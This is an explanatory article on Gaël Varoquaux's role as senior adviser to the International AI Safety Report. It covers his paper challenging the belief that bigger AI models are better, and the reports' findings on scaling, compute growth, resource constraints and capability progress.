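# Gaël Varoquaux as a senior adviser to the International AI Safety Report

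## Who Varoquaux is and what the report's senior advisers do

Gaël Varoquaux is a French machine-learning researcher and one of the senior advisers to the International AI Safety Report, a recurring review of the scientific evidence on advanced AI's capabilities, its risks and how to limit them. Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, chairs the report. Senior advisers counsel its writers but have no final say over the text. Varoquaux is also known for arguing in a paper against the belief that bigger AI systems are better.

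He came to AI from physics. According to Université Paris-Saclay's profile *Gaël Varoquaux* (2023), he began a doctorate in quantum physics in 2005 under Alain Aspect, who later won a Nobel Prize, and worked on cooling atoms and using them to measure gravity. Software problems he met during the thesis drew him towards computing. After doing research in Italy and working at Enthought, an American scientific-software company, he returned to France in 2008 to work on brain imaging at Inria, the national research institute for digital science. That work led to scikit-learn, a free Python library that lets non-specialists use standard machine-learning methods. He now heads Soda, an Inria team whose work combines computer science, statistics, the social sciences and health. In early 2024 Inria moved the development of scikit-learn to a spin-off, Probabl, where Varoquaux (2025) reports in *2024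 highlights* that he spends 10% of his time.

He also sat on a commission that the French government set up in September 2023 to advise it on AI. The commission had 15 members, including its two chairs, the economist Philippe Aghion and Anne Bouverot. In his slides *AI impact, futures stakes, and governance*, Varoquaux (2024) counts eight technology executives, four academics and three people from civil society among them. Yann LeCun, then at Meta, and Arthur Mensch of the French AI company Mistral were members. The commission held 600 hearings and, in March 2024, delivered 25 recommendations in *AI* (French Artificial Intelligence Commission, 2024). Its members gave the text their "general approval" and described it as a majority consensus, so Varoquaux may not agree with everything in it.

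### Where the report came from and who decides what

While that commission was sitting, the British government held an AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. According to the UK government's *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), thirty countries agreed there to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks of the most advanced AI, and the UK, as host, commissioned Bengio to lead the work. In *The International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, Bengio names the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that reviews climate research for governments, as his inspiration. An interim report came out in May 2024 for a summit in Seoul. The first full report followed on 29 January 2025, shortly before a summit in Paris, and a second in February 2026.

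All of them deal with general-purpose AI, which is AI that can perform a wide variety of tasks. The models behind chatbots are a familiar example. Two more terms matter for what Varoquaux and the reports say about progress. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Scaling means improving AI by using larger models, more training data and more training compute.

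The UK government published the rules for producing the first two reports in February 2024, in the *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024). The Chair chooses the writing group, the experts who draft the text, from a range of backgrounds. A secretariat, which for these reports sat in the UK AI Safety Institute, handles recruitment and advises on the mix of backgrounds. The Chair also appoints the senior advisers, whose job the rules define in one line as "to provide direction, advice, and support to the writing group". The rules don't specify how many drafts an adviser sees, how much time the job should take, or what the writers must do with advice they reject.

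Governments take part through a different body, the Expert Advisory Panel. International organisations and the countries that attended the Bletchley summit nominate its members. The Panel advises the Chair on content, meets at least twice during work on each report and comments on drafts. The secretariat then collates the comments and coordinates the edits.

In the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio (2025) also thanks outside reviewers from civil society, such as the Royal Society and the Mozilla Foundation, and from industry, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. The UK government maintains that neither industry nor government had any influence over the content. Taken literally, this is hard to reconcile with the review process, because the Chair and writers used reviewers' comments where they saw the need. The claim makes sense if it is about who made the decisions,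 since companies and governments could send comments but the scientists were free to reject them.

When Panel members disagree, the Chair and secretariat first try to bring them to a consensus, and if that fails, the Chair decides. Panel members then see a near-final version, and only they may ask for a footnote or an appendix entry if they still disagree. A senior adviser who thinks a passage is wrong can argue the point with the writers or with Bengio, but has no way to record a personal dissent under the UK government's rules. The Chair has final authority over the report's scope, the membership of the writing group and the content, including the wording.

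A sceptical adviser still has a way to influence the text, because the same rules require the reports to set out where experts agree, and where and why they disagree. An adviser who doubts that scaling will keep delivering progress could cite this requirement and ask the writers to describe that doubt as one side of an ongoing scientific dispute. It is not known whether Varoquaux ever did so.

Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) describe the process for the 2026 report slightly differently. Outside specialists read early drafts. A consolidated draft then goes to the Panel, the senior advisers, companies and civil-society groups, and the writers and the Chair incorporate the feedback "where appropriate". Senior advisers therefore seem to review a consolidated draft more than they steer the writing from the start, though the description neither mentions nor rules out earlier advice.

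### Whom Varoquaux represents

Varoquaux works at a French state institute, but Bengio chose him as a senior adviser for his expertise, not to represent France. France's nominee on the Panel for the interim report was Guillaume Avrin, then of the General Directorate for Enterprises, a department of the economy ministry. Avrin kept the seat for the 2025 report. The UK government's *International AI Safety Report* still listed him as a member, by then as national coordinator for AI, when officials updated the membership list in July 2025.

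Official publicity has helped blur the difference. Mila's *Launch of the First International Report on AI Safety* (2025), an announcement from the Montreal institute that Bengio founded, refers to 96 experts "nominated by 30 countries, the UN, EU, and OECD", but only 33 of them were nominated that way.

The published totals of experts also differ. The interim report lists 75, excluding Bengio: 32 Panel members, 26 senior advisers, 16 members of the writing group and a scientific lead. The 2025 report's total of 96 includes Bengio, 33 Panel members, 32 senior advisers, 28 members of the writing group, a lead writer and a scientific lead. The figure of 100 on the British government's web page for the 2025 report appears to be the same 96, rounded up. For the 2026 report, the writers say only that there were over 100.

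Varoquaux is on the list of senior advisers in all three reports, starting with *International scientific report on the safety of advanced AI* (Bengio, 2024) in May 2024 and continuing through the 2025 and 2026 editions. Between the 2025 and 2026 editions, the team issued two Key Updates, which are shorter supplements on new developments. *Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) lists him among 23 senior advisers. Mila's staff profile *Cassidy MacNeil* credits the First Key Update to many of the same people, so he probably advised on that one too. He is one of 16 senior advisers from the original 26 who were still on the list in 2026.

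The advisers hold very different opinions about AI, so the role itself doesn't indicate what any of them thinks. Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, has warned for years that people could lose control of highly capable systems. Arvind Narayanan of Princeton co-wrote *AI Snake Oil*, a book against exaggerated claims about what AI can do. Both have served since the interim report. Geoffrey Hinton and Daron Acemoglu joined for the 2025 report. Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the dangers of AI, while Acemoglu, an economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, expects only modest economic gains from the technology in the coming decade. On hype, at least, Varoquaux is closer to Narayanan and Acemoglu than to Russell and Hinton.

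### What being on the list implies

Under the rules, the writers and senior advisers "assume shared credit as contributors". Catalogues can overstate this credit. In a French research archive, the entry for the interim report, *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, by Bengio, Mindermann and colleagues, lists writers, senior advisers and government nominees alike as authors. Varoquaux therefore appears there as a co-author, with nothing to distinguish his part from that of the people who drafted the report.

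The interim report carries a disclaimer in which Bengio states that the text "does not represent the views" of its Chair, any single writer or adviser, or the governments behind it. The 2025 report repeats the sentence. From the Second Key Update onwards, the wording softens to "does not necessarily represent". The newer wording allows that a contributor may well agree with the text, but under either version a reader needs other evidence before attributing its views to Varoquaux.

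The contributors speak as a group in one passage of the 2025 report, where they write that they "continue to disagree on several questions, minor and major", about capabilities, risks and ways of reducing them, but consider the report essential for improving understanding of the technology. The interim report has a similar passage. At most, being named in the report commits Varoquaux to the view that it is worth producing and that its contributors disagree on some questions.

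### What he has said himself

No public statement by Varoquaux about his work on the drafts has come to light, in English or in French. In his review of 2024, the year of the interim report, he writes at some length about the French commission, which he calls "a ton of work" and a very interesting experience, but he does not mention the safety report. Little follows from this, because the rules require publication of the contributors' names but not of their comments. An adviser may have written pages of criticism, or a couple of lines, without leaving any public trace.

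Two of his public statements bear on why someone with his doubts might take part, although he has not offered either as his reason for joining. One comes from a speech he gave on receiving an honorary doctorate from UCLouvain in Belgium. In an extract he published on 1 March 2025, *Science must drive the narratives that shape society* (Varoquaux, 2025), he argues that academics have a responsibility for the story that society tells itself about technology. He wants them to make "a sober assessment" of AI ("a new industrial revolution, they say"), "without false promises and blind spots". A review of evidence by independent scientists is one way of doing that, and a person who thinks the prevailing story is inflated has good reason to take part. But the extract came out a month after the 2025 report and does not refer to it, and Varoquaux may have been thinking of his own research and teaching.

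The other is a proposal that he presented at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai in July 2024, some weeks after the interim report came out. The French Artificial Intelligence Commission wanted governments to found a World AI Organization by treaty. States and intergovernmental bodies would fill half of its seats, and individuals from research, companies, private bodies that serve the general interest, and local territories would fill the other half. The organisation would set binding standards for AI systems and for auditing them, assess the state of knowledge on AI and its effects "like the IPCC", and choose directions for projects in the global public interest. Varoquaux's Shanghai slides list the same three tasks, except that the organisation would only give advice on the third.

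The task of assessing knowledge is very close to what Bengio's writers were already doing, with the same climate body as their model. The rest of the plan differs from Bengio's report, which may not recommend policies, let alone set standards, and which companies can comment on but do not help govern. The commission was also unenthusiastic about the summit that produced the report, where in its view "discourses based on existential risks" had prevailed, and it described the international initiatives of the time as scattered and without binding force. Someone who backed the commission's proposal could have seen the safety report as a first part of the international system they wanted, or as a narrower project with the wrong emphasis that needed people like Varoquaux inside it. Varoquaux has not said whether he held either view.

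The UN has since created its own body to assess the evidence, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. According to Mila, the panel released a preliminary report on 1 July 2026, with Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa as co-chairs.

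## Varoquaux's case against making AI systems ever larger

In September 2024, four months after the interim report came out, Varoquaux posted the paper *Hype, Sustainability, and the Price of the Bigger-is-Better Paradigm in AI* with Sasha Luccioni of the AI company Hugging Face and Meredith Whittaker of the messaging service Signal. They revised it in March 2025 and published it that year at FAccT, an academic conference on fairness, accountability and transparency in computing. They dispute the beliefs that greater scale drives improvements in AI performance and that all interesting problems in AI need large models. They use the term "bigger-is-better paradigm" for the wider outlook that a larger system is always more valuable, powerful and interesting.

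Varoquaux and his co-authors do not deny that scale can help, but they think the field concentrates too heavily on it and undervalues other kinds of research. Much of the paper is about the harm they expect the race for scale to do to the environment, privacy and the distribution of power. This argument relies on their scientific one, because the harm would be easier to defend if AI could improve only by growing.

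### Model size and performance

The main evidence is six plots of results on public benchmarks, the standard tests researchers use to compare models. In most of the plots, the horizontal axis is the memory a model takes up, which depends on its number of parameters, the values adjusted during training. Each parameter takes two bytes in the number format the paper uses, so a 1 GB model has about 500 million of them. For five of the tasks, the paper gives a rough size at which a model does well.

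| Task | Benchmark | Size of a model that does well |
|---|---|---|
| Outlining organs in medical scans | FLARE 2023 | 1 GB |
| Detecting objects in photographs | COCO | 0.7 GB |
| Labelling every part of a scene | ADE20K | up to 3 GB |
| Turning text into numbers that capture its meaning | Massive Text Embedding Benchmark | 1.3 GB |
| General language tasks | Open LLM Leaderboard | more than 20 GB |

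On many tasks, scores rise with model size and then level off. On the language-model leaderboard, scores differ as much among models of similar size as between size classes, so other factors must also matter a good deal. Varoquaux and colleagues point to model design, the quality of the training data, and fine-tuning, which is further training for a particular use.

The remaining plot compares training time on tables of data, such as business records. It comes from a benchmark that Varoquaux built with Léo Grinsztajn and Edouard Oyallon. Tree-based models, which make predictions through a series of simple tests on the data, predicted better than neural networks and trained much faster.

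The authors add examples from applied research. Eriksson and colleagues found that deep learning was no better than logistic regression, a simple statistical method, at predicting whether patients would still have seizures after epilepsy surgery. Rajkomar and colleagues reported good predictions from hospital records with deep learning, but their appendices show that logistic regression did equally well. Fu and colleagues built a robot that can serve dishes and do other household chores with a vision network of 11 million parameters, which takes up 22 MB. The authors attribute the robot's abilities to its training alongside a human.

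### What growth costs

Varoquaux and his co-authors use data from the research group Epoch to describe the growth of AI systems. The number of parameters in large models was doubling every five months, or growing more than fivefold each year, while the price of a gigabyte of memory had hardly changed in a decade. In 2013, a day of computing on a gaming console was enough to train a notable model. By 2020, the largest training runs had outgrown the world's biggest supercomputers. A single training run for a large model could cost tens to hundreds of millions of dollars.

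Costs continue after training. Over two decades, the compute needed for one inference, or query to a trained model, has grown faster than hardware has improved. The paper puts the cost of running ChatGPT in 2023 at $700,000 a day and OpenAI's estimated loss for 2024 at $5 billion. Varoquaux and his co-authors concede that queries are getting cheaper for a model of a given size, but they expect rising use to outweigh the savings. This would be an example of the Jevons paradox, in which people often use more of a resource in total once technology uses it more efficiently.

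They also cite Thompson and colleagues, who analysed 1,527 machine-learning papers and extrapolated from past progress. Thompson's group estimated that reaching a 5% error rate on ImageNet, a test of image recognition, would take 567 times more compute. This extrapolation assumes that methods keep improving as they did before, and a better design could make it obsolete.

A hypothetical example, not taken from the paper, shows how returns can diminish. Suppose a model's error is proportional to training compute raised to the power −0.05. Each tenfold increase in compute then multiplies the error by 10^(−0.05), or about 0.89, a cut of 11%. A model that started with 20% of its answers wrong would get 17.8% wrong after the first tenfold increase and 15.9% after the second. Halving the error would take about a million times the compute.

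But the curve in this example never goes flat. Every tenfold increase removes the same share of the remaining error, so progress gets more expensive but continues for as long as someone pays for it. A true plateau would be worse for the companies building large models, because extra compute would then bring no improvement. The paper refers to both diminishing returns and saturation without clearly distinguishing them.

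### Where the belief in scale comes from

Varoquaux and colleagues trace the paradigm to AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012. Its creators, who included Geoffrey Hinton, now a fellow senior adviser, combined a neural network, a large dataset and graphics processors (GPUs), chips originally made for video games. They wrote that their results could improve "simply by waiting for faster GPUs and bigger datasets to become available". AlexNet was also much more efficient than earlier systems. With a few GPUs, it outperformed systems that ran on tens of thousands of ordinary processors. Researchers then used the new method to train much larger models, another example of the Jevons paradox.

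From there, the authors argue, the belief became a self-sustaining norm. Researchers use a handful of benchmarks to judge which system is best, and they prefer to improve their scores by scaling up. Reviewers ask for larger experiments, and one wondered whether the problem a paper studied "would vanish as the data and model become larger". University labs that cannot afford such experiments turn to companies for computing power, and this dependence makes it harder for them to question the companies' approach. The authors find the same assumption in press coverage and in rules such as the EU's AI Act, which treat larger models as more powerful and more dangerous.

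In *2025 highlights*, Varoquaux (2026) describes this part of the work as a study of the wording in pivotal publications and company communications. The examples make it plausible that the norm exists, but one reviewer's remark can't show how common it is. Some of the company statements in the paper are also evidence against the norm. OpenAI advertised a small model in 2024 as "advancing cost-efficient intelligence", and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, proposed measuring progress by output per dollar and per watt. Researchers may also have adopted the norm simply because larger models kept performing better.

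### The three recommendations

The paper asks the research community to change its habits but does not propose a limit on model size. It argues that researchers should value work on smaller systems, including questions that matter at any scale, such as how a model can estimate its own uncertainty or tell cause from correlation. It also argues that they should report the compute, energy and memory their experiments use, and that reviewers should stop demanding experiments more expensive than those a team has already run.

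All three rest on a picture of progress with two axes, task performance and computing resources. The best systems form a line, called a Pareto frontier, on which nobody can improve performance without using more resources. Headlines usually go to researchers who extend the line by using more resources. The authors want equal credit for those who get the same performance from less. Speaking only for himself, Varoquaux writes in his review that he wants to push towards efficiency, and calls resource-intensive progress "the easy route to task performance".

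### What the evidence supports

The paper gives good evidence that scale can be insufficient and is often unnecessary, but this doesn't mean scale is useless at the frontier. If logistic regression matches deep learning on hospital records, a hospital has no reason to pay for a larger model. Scores also vary widely among models of similar size, which is hard to explain if only size matters.

The evidence is much weaker for the claim that scale does not improve the most advanced systems. In the abstract, Varoquaux and his co-authors say they refute the assumption "that performance improvements are driven by increased scale", which a reader could easily take as this stronger claim. The body of the paper argues only that scale is one factor among many.

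The plots could not settle the stronger claim, because they compare finished models that also differ in age, data and training. A proper test would vary only the scale. The language-model plot also ends well below the size of frontier models. At two bytes per parameter, the 21.5 GB marked on it corresponds to about 11 billion parameters, although the text refers to models with "hundreds of billions". DeepSeek-V3, which the paper discusses elsewhere, has 671 billion parameters and would need about 1.3 terabytes in the same format.

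Benchmarks are also unreliable evidence of saturation. The authors argue, with good reason, that benchmarks are poor guides to real usefulness, because models may have seen the answers in training or may exploit shortcuts. But a poor test can hide progress as well as exaggerate it. Scores also flatten when models approach a test's maximum score, and a harder test might still separate them.

The paper gives several examples of interesting problems that don't need large models, which is enough to refute the belief that *all* of them do. Few defenders of scaling would make so strong a claim, but they can argue that some of the most valuable problems need large models and that nobody knows in advance which ones.

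Their best-known argument is *The Bitter Lesson*, a short 2019 essay by Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning. Sutton argued that in chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision, researchers gained at first from building human knowledge into their programs, but general methods that could exploit more computation eventually overtook those programs. The Gradient's *Shape, Symmetries, and Structure* describes the same pattern in recent machine learning, where carefully designed, mathematically principled models have brought marginal gains while engineering at scale has brought "remarkable new capabilities unpredicted by existing theory".

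Varoquaux and colleagues call Sutton's lesson "partly incorrect". Sutton expected computation to keep getting cheaper, but they reply that AI has used more of it largely because people have spent more. This is a fair correction to his explanation, and it matters for the future because budgets limit how far spending can grow. It doesn't refute the historical pattern he described, though, because a method that makes good use of extra compute can win whether the compute comes from cheaper chips or a larger budget.

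Defenders can also deny that efficiency and scale conflict. A company that learns to get more from each operation can use the saving to build a larger model, as the paper's own account of AlexNet illustrates. Small gains may also matter more than they seem to. If a task has a hundred steps, each with an independent 1% chance of failure, the whole task succeeds about 37% of the time. Cutting each step's failure rate by the 21% from the earlier illustration raises that to about 45%, and the relative gain is larger on longer tasks.

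### Reasoning models, agents and mathematics

Since the paper, Varoquaux has raised his estimate of what the most advanced systems can do, but he is not known to have withdrawn his criticism of scale. Both views appear in the science column he writes for the French business newspaper *Les Echos*, which he republishes in English under *AI posts* on his website. He opens an early column, "Do AIs reason or recite?", by saying that chatbots "often lack logic" despite their apparent intelligence.

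By June 2025 he was more impressed. *AIs that break down questions reason better* (Varoquaux, 2025) reports his own informal tests of chatbots. They could solve the riddle about ferrying a fox, a chicken and a sack of corn across a river, even after he swapped in other animals, but he suspected that they were working by analogy with the familiar version. Most played tic-tac-toe badly and sometimes declared victory after losing, but they became unbeatable with the "reasoning" option switched on.

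He attributes the difference to how developers train reasoning models such as DeepSeek R1. The model attempts many problems with known answers, and reinforcement learning strengthens the reasoning patterns that succeed. In his account, the model still works by analogy, but it uses the analogy to make a plan and then solves the smaller problems one at a time. He ends with the cost, comparing the use of such a model for tic-tac-toe to taking a sledgehammer to a fly, since programmers have known for decades how to write a small program that plays the game.

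Two weeks later, in *AI agents that use tools* (2025), Varoquaux gave a similar account of agents, AI systems that carry out tasks by operating other software. They learn by trial and error which sequences of steps work. He thinks they open new possibilities, but they take many steps per task and so use far more computation, which he considers "an important hurdle to democratization of AI".

Both sides can cite these systems as evidence. As Varoquaux's paper would lead one to expect, the gains came from a new training method and not just from larger models. But the new method is to learn by trial and error and use more computation on each answer, and Sutton's essay recommends general methods of this kind. Sutton is one of the two researchers whose Turing Award for reinforcement learning Varoquaux mentions in the column on agents.

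Varoquaux's own field has also changed. In *TabICL* (2025), he writes that tree-based models were "for long" the best at capturing the structure of tables. Newer systems use transformers, the type of neural network behind chatbots, trained on large numbers of simulated tables. His team's version, TabICL, was among the best by July 2025. The March revision's claim that trees predict better on such data was therefore out of date within months, partly because of his own work. In an earlier transformer system, part of the computation grows with the square of the number of rows, so doubling the rows quadruples that part. His team designed TabICL to need less computation and to run well without a GPU. In the January 2026 review, he says he fears that research on tables is heading into "a race for scale again".

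That review repeats the paper's argument and adds a warning that circular investment between AI companies and their suppliers could feed a bubble. Varoquaux also has a professional stake in the question. Later the same month, Varoquaux (2026) announced that he was becoming chief science officer of Probabl, which supports companies that use scikit-learn, a library known mainly for modest, specialised models. This doesn't make him wrong, and it gives him close knowledge of what businesses use, but readers should know about it, as they should if a defender of scaling works for a company selling large models.

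A result in mathematics has since put Varoquaux's case to a harder test. Fortune (2026) reports that in May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved an 80-year-old conjecture by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. The model was general-purpose, not built for mathematics, according to QOSHE's *An AI solution to an 80‑year‑old problem has shocked mathematicians* (2026). Varoquaux introduces his column on the result, listed under *research posts* as "Will Intellectual Bulldozers Solve Math?", by saying the model succeeded where the best human minds had failed for decades. He invites readers to rethink "what artificial intelligence really changes about our professions".

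The result fits what Varoquaux wrote in early 2025, that superhuman ability of the kind AI shows at Go "could also emerge in fundamental mathematics". It is harder to reconcile with the 2024 paper, which called general intelligence an "ill-defined, illusory, and unattainable" goal and doubted tests of machine reasoning because models exploit shortcuts. The model could not have memorised a published solution, because nobody had solved the problem before. Still, it is unclear from the disproof how much scale, training methods and the time the model spent on the problem each contributed.

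Scale was more visible in a later OpenAI result. Gizmodo reports that human researchers worked with around 10,000 AI agents for just under ninety hours to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. If all the agents ran throughout, their combined running time was about a century. A dispute over how the company had reached the result soon overshadowed the announcement.

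Varoquaux discusses credit in a column titled "How much plagiarism is there in the mathematical genius of big AI?" He accepts in his introduction that OpenAI's systems are solving famous problems one after another, but he is troubled that researchers recognise in the solutions their own unfinished work, which they had been exploring with the same tools.

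## What the reports concluded about capabilities and scaling

The interim report and the 2025 report credit scaling with most of the recent progress in general-purpose AI, but leave open whether it can fix the technology's remaining failings. Both present doubts like Varoquaux's as one side of a dispute among experts. The reports focus on the most advanced systems, for which his paper offers the least evidence. Many of his examples, such as models that outline organs in medical scans, are narrow AI, which the reports mostly leave out.

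### What the systems could and could not do

*International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) lists abilities and limits on which most experts agreed. Bengio and his team revised the lists eight months later for the 2025 report.

| | Interim report | 2025 report |
|---|---|---|
| Programming | Helping programmers, writing short programs | Helping programmers, doing small to medium-sized software tasks |
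| Mathematics and science | Textbook problems | Textbook problems up to graduate level |
| Conversation | Fluent over several turns | Fluent in many languages |
| Still out of reach | Household robotics; reliably avoiding false statements; developing entirely novel complex ideas | Household robotics; consistently avoiding false statements; long independent projects, such as several days of programming or research |

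In the later list, AI can also make images that are hard to tell from photographs, summarise information from many sources, and work with text, video and speech together. "Entirely novel complex ideas" no longer appears among the things AI cannot do.

The interim report also records a dispute about causal reasoning, the ability to work out what produces an effect rather than what tends to accompany it. A model might learn from hospital records that patients on a certain drug die more often, without accounting for the fact that doctors give the drug to the sickest patients. Scores on broad tests had risen predictably as models grew, but researchers disagreed about whether this showed progress in causal reasoning. A model could give the right answer without identifying the cause. Researchers generally agreed that AI still reasoned less well than people.

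In the 2025 report, critics of deep learning still raise the issue of causal reasoning, but the summary describes the dispute over scaling more practically, as one about whether scaling can make AI reliable at acting in the physical world and carrying out long computer tasks. Researchers can test those abilities more directly than they can test understanding.

The writers had new results from GPQA Diamond, a set of hard multiple-choice science questions. OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 33% in June 2023, slightly better than guessing. GPT-4o reached 49% in May 2024, and o1-preview reached 70% that September, which matched experts with doctorates in the relevant subjects. The last gain came partly from a "chain of thought", in which the model writes out intermediate steps and tries different approaches before it answers.

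Inference scaling means giving a trained model more computation for each problem. Two studies cited in the 2025 report found that performance rises roughly with the logarithm of that computation, so each equal gain requires multiplying the computation again. Varoquaux's paper describes similar diminishing returns for training.

The new models still had odd weaknesses. Adding plainly irrelevant sentences to primary-school mathematics problems reduced o1-preview's accuracy by 17.5%. In tests of AI research engineering, AI agents did better than human experts when both had up to two hours, but the humans did better when both had eight.

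OpenAI shared early results from its o3 model after the team stopped writing on 5 December 2024 but before the report came out. In a Chair's note, Bengio reported that o3 did much better than any earlier model on some of the hardest tests of programming, abstract reasoning and scientific reasoning. He called one result a breakthrough that "many experts, including myself, thought was out of reach until recently". He took the results as evidence that progress might stay fast or even accelerate, and that inference scaling might overcome earlier limitations. Inference scaling would also make models more expensive to use, although the Chinese company DeepSeek had shown with its R1 model that researchers were reducing the cost. There was not yet any public evidence of how o3 performed on open-ended work.

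### How much of the projected advance comes from compute

The interim report and the 2025 report both estimated that the training compute of leading models was growing fourfold each year, their training data 2.5-fold and the energy used to train them threefold. They differed on algorithmic efficiency, or how little compute a method needs to reach a given level of performance. The interim report estimated that it was growing 1.5- to 3-fold a year, while the 2025 report estimated threefold and marked that figure as less certain than the others.

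The interim report projects from these rates that, by the end of 2026, some models will use 40 to 100 times as much training compute as the largest models of 2023, with methods 3 to 20 times as efficient. The 2025 report projects roughly 100 times the compute and 27 times the efficiency by the same date, and 10,000 times the 2023 compute by 2030. All these projections assume that recent trends continue. The 2025 report describes the growth in compute as probably feasible until the end of the decade, given the necessary investment and policy decisions, but more likely to become infeasible after that.

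In the 2025 report, compute grows fourfold a year and the efficiency with which it is used grows threefold. Together they have the same effect as 12 times the compute with unchanged methods, or about 1,700 times (64 × 27) over three years. Because the factors multiply, the fairest way to compare their contributions is to count doublings. Fourfold growth is two doublings and threefold growth is about 1.58, so compute supplies about 56% of the yearly advance and efficiency about 44%. At the bottom of the interim report's range, where efficiency grows only 1.5-fold a year, its share falls to about 23%.

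Compute grew because companies spent more and because each dollar bought more computation. According to the 2025 report, a dollar bought about 1.35 times more compute each year, so companies had to spend about three times as much to quadruple their compute in a year. Higher spending then accounts for about 44% of the total yearly advance, cheaper computation for 12% and better algorithms for the remaining 44%. The report likewise concludes that investment in more chips, rather than better ones, was the main driver of compute growth. Varoquaux and his co-authors made the same point in their reply to Sutton.

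These percentages are uncertain. One study in the 2025 report found that some algorithmic improvements help more at large scale than at small scale, so part of the efficiency gain may depend on having large amounts of compute. The calculation also leaves out improvements made after the main training. A review of 16 such techniques found that each typically used less than 1% of the original training compute but improved results about as much as five times more training compute would have, which can exceed the gain from a year of compute growth.

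A twelvefold increase in effective compute does not make a model twelve times as capable. "Scaling laws" describe how a model's errors in predicting the next word fall as compute and data grow. They have held while training compute increased by factors of a million to a billion, but they are empirical, and no theory guarantees that they will continue to hold. They are also poor predictors of when a particular skill will appear.

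### Energy, chips, data and money

The 2025 report projected that the largest training runs of 2030 would need between 1 and 5 gigawatts of power. One provider had already bought a data centre with a 960-megawatt supply, which the interim report estimated was enough for about 100 times GPT-4's training compute. The 2025 report concluded that energy would probably not stop compute from growing at its current rate before 2030. The interim report gave more space to the difficulty of upgrading the American grid, where planning, approval and construction take a long time.

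Chip factories take three to five years to build, but an analysis in the 2025 report estimated that chip production could still support a training run 100,000 times larger than GPT-4's by 2030, ten times more than the trend requires. Connecting the chips may be harder. Some estimates suggest that limits on moving information between them would cap training runs at somewhere between 10,000 and 10 million times the size of GPT-4's. The trend would reach the lower figure in 2030.

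Data was the most uncertain constraint. Training sets had grown about tenfold every three years, fast enough to use up human-written text on the internet by 2030. Developers could reuse text, and the interim report cites evidence that training on the same data four times helps roughly as much as having four times the data, with smaller benefits after that. They could also train on images, audio and video, or on AI-generated text. Generated data had worked best in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers. In medical research, checking a single answer may take months of experiments.

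The 2025 report said it was unclear "whether the economic returns are large enough to justify the expense" for companies. Even if the price of compute kept falling at the recent rate, 10,000 times the compute would cost nearly 1,400 times as much, so a training run that cost $100 million in 2023 would grow into one costing almost $140 billion. The interim report had estimated that large technology companies had enough cash to scale up their latest training runs 100 to 1,000 times, and that going further would be harder to finance.

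Investors have kept funding AI so far, but doubts about returns remain. The Next Web reports that Jasjeet Sekhon, Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer, admitted in August 2026 that AI revenues did not yet justify the industry's capital spending. He described the spending as a bet on AI that improves itself, and warned of a possible "air pocket".

### Room for a sceptic

Neither report gives a single forecast. The 2025 report states that capabilities could advance "slowly, rapidly, or extremely rapidly", and that "both expert opinions and available evidence support each of these trajectories". The interim report describes the most sceptical group more bluntly: "Some experts think a slowdown of progress is by far most likely". This is honest about the disagreement, but without probabilities, almost any outcome would fit the range. Later events can therefore hardly count against the reports,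 though they can count against particular experts' forecasts.

Several passages are close to Varoquaux's position. The 2025 International AI Safety Report describes critics who contend that deep learning "has fundamental limitations which cannot be solved through scaling alone". The interim report links the discovery of scaling laws to a "compute-centric view of AI development" at some leading companies, which resembles the norm that Varoquaux and his co-authors criticise.

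Some of the evidence also supports Varoquaux's position. GPT-4 at first scored 42.5% on MATH, a test of mathematical problem-solving, but researchers later reached 84.3% with the same model by using better techniques. Llama 2 7B, with 7 billion parameters, matched a 175-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 on a broad test of knowledge. A smaller model is usually much cheaper to run, though it does not always take less compute to train, because its developers may train it on more data.

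Other passages conflict with the paper's abstract, which rejects scale as the driver of better performance. According to the interim report, "many AI researchers agree that scaling has driven most of the increase" in advanced capabilities. The 2025 report attributes recent progress "mostly" to scaling and adds that "evidence suggests that further resource scaling will increase overall AI capabilities". It also notes that nobody had scientifically established that the main scaling laws had broken down, despite news reports that they had.

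*A Frugal AI Framework for India* (2026) gives a moderate reading of Varoquaux's paper, in which scale is not enough to explain progress and not every valuable application needs it. On this reading, the paper conflicts less with the 2025 report, which is compatible with both claims. *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025), a critical response to the report, cites Varoquaux's paper and objects that the report "centers the role of scaling as potentially pivotal to further progress in AI", but grants that it acknowledges disagreement among experts.

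The similarities are not evidence that Varoquaux influenced the text. The interim report made the sceptics' case before his paper came out. The paper and the reports also share sources, including Epoch's data on the growth of AI and the estimate of OpenAI's daily running costs in 2023. Neither report's discussion of scaling mentions Varoquaux by name. The 2025 team considered evidence published up to 5 December 2024, so they could have used his paper. They cite studies by number, so the absence of his name does not rule out a citation, but a citation would show only that they knew the paper.

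### Progress since January 2025

The Chair's note has held up well. *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, published in Transformer with the First Key Update in October 2025, describes reasoning models as "background infrastructure" that millions of people use daily. Nine months earlier, these models had been a new development with uncertain implications. In PR Newswire's *First Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released*, Bengio describes progress since January as rapid and consistent. The Second Key Update, a month later, covers risk management and adds little on this question.

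The International AI Safety Report of February 2026 describes gold-medal performance by AI systems on problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad. AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that would take a person about half an hour, up from less than ten minutes a year before. Performance was still uneven, and leading systems could fail to count the objects in a picture. The report attributes a growing share of the improvement to techniques applied after initial training, including inference scaling, but adds that "using more computing power for initial training continues to also improve model capabilities". It again allows for three paths to 2030: a slowdown or plateau, growth at current rates, or a dramatic acceleration if AI begins to speed up AI research.

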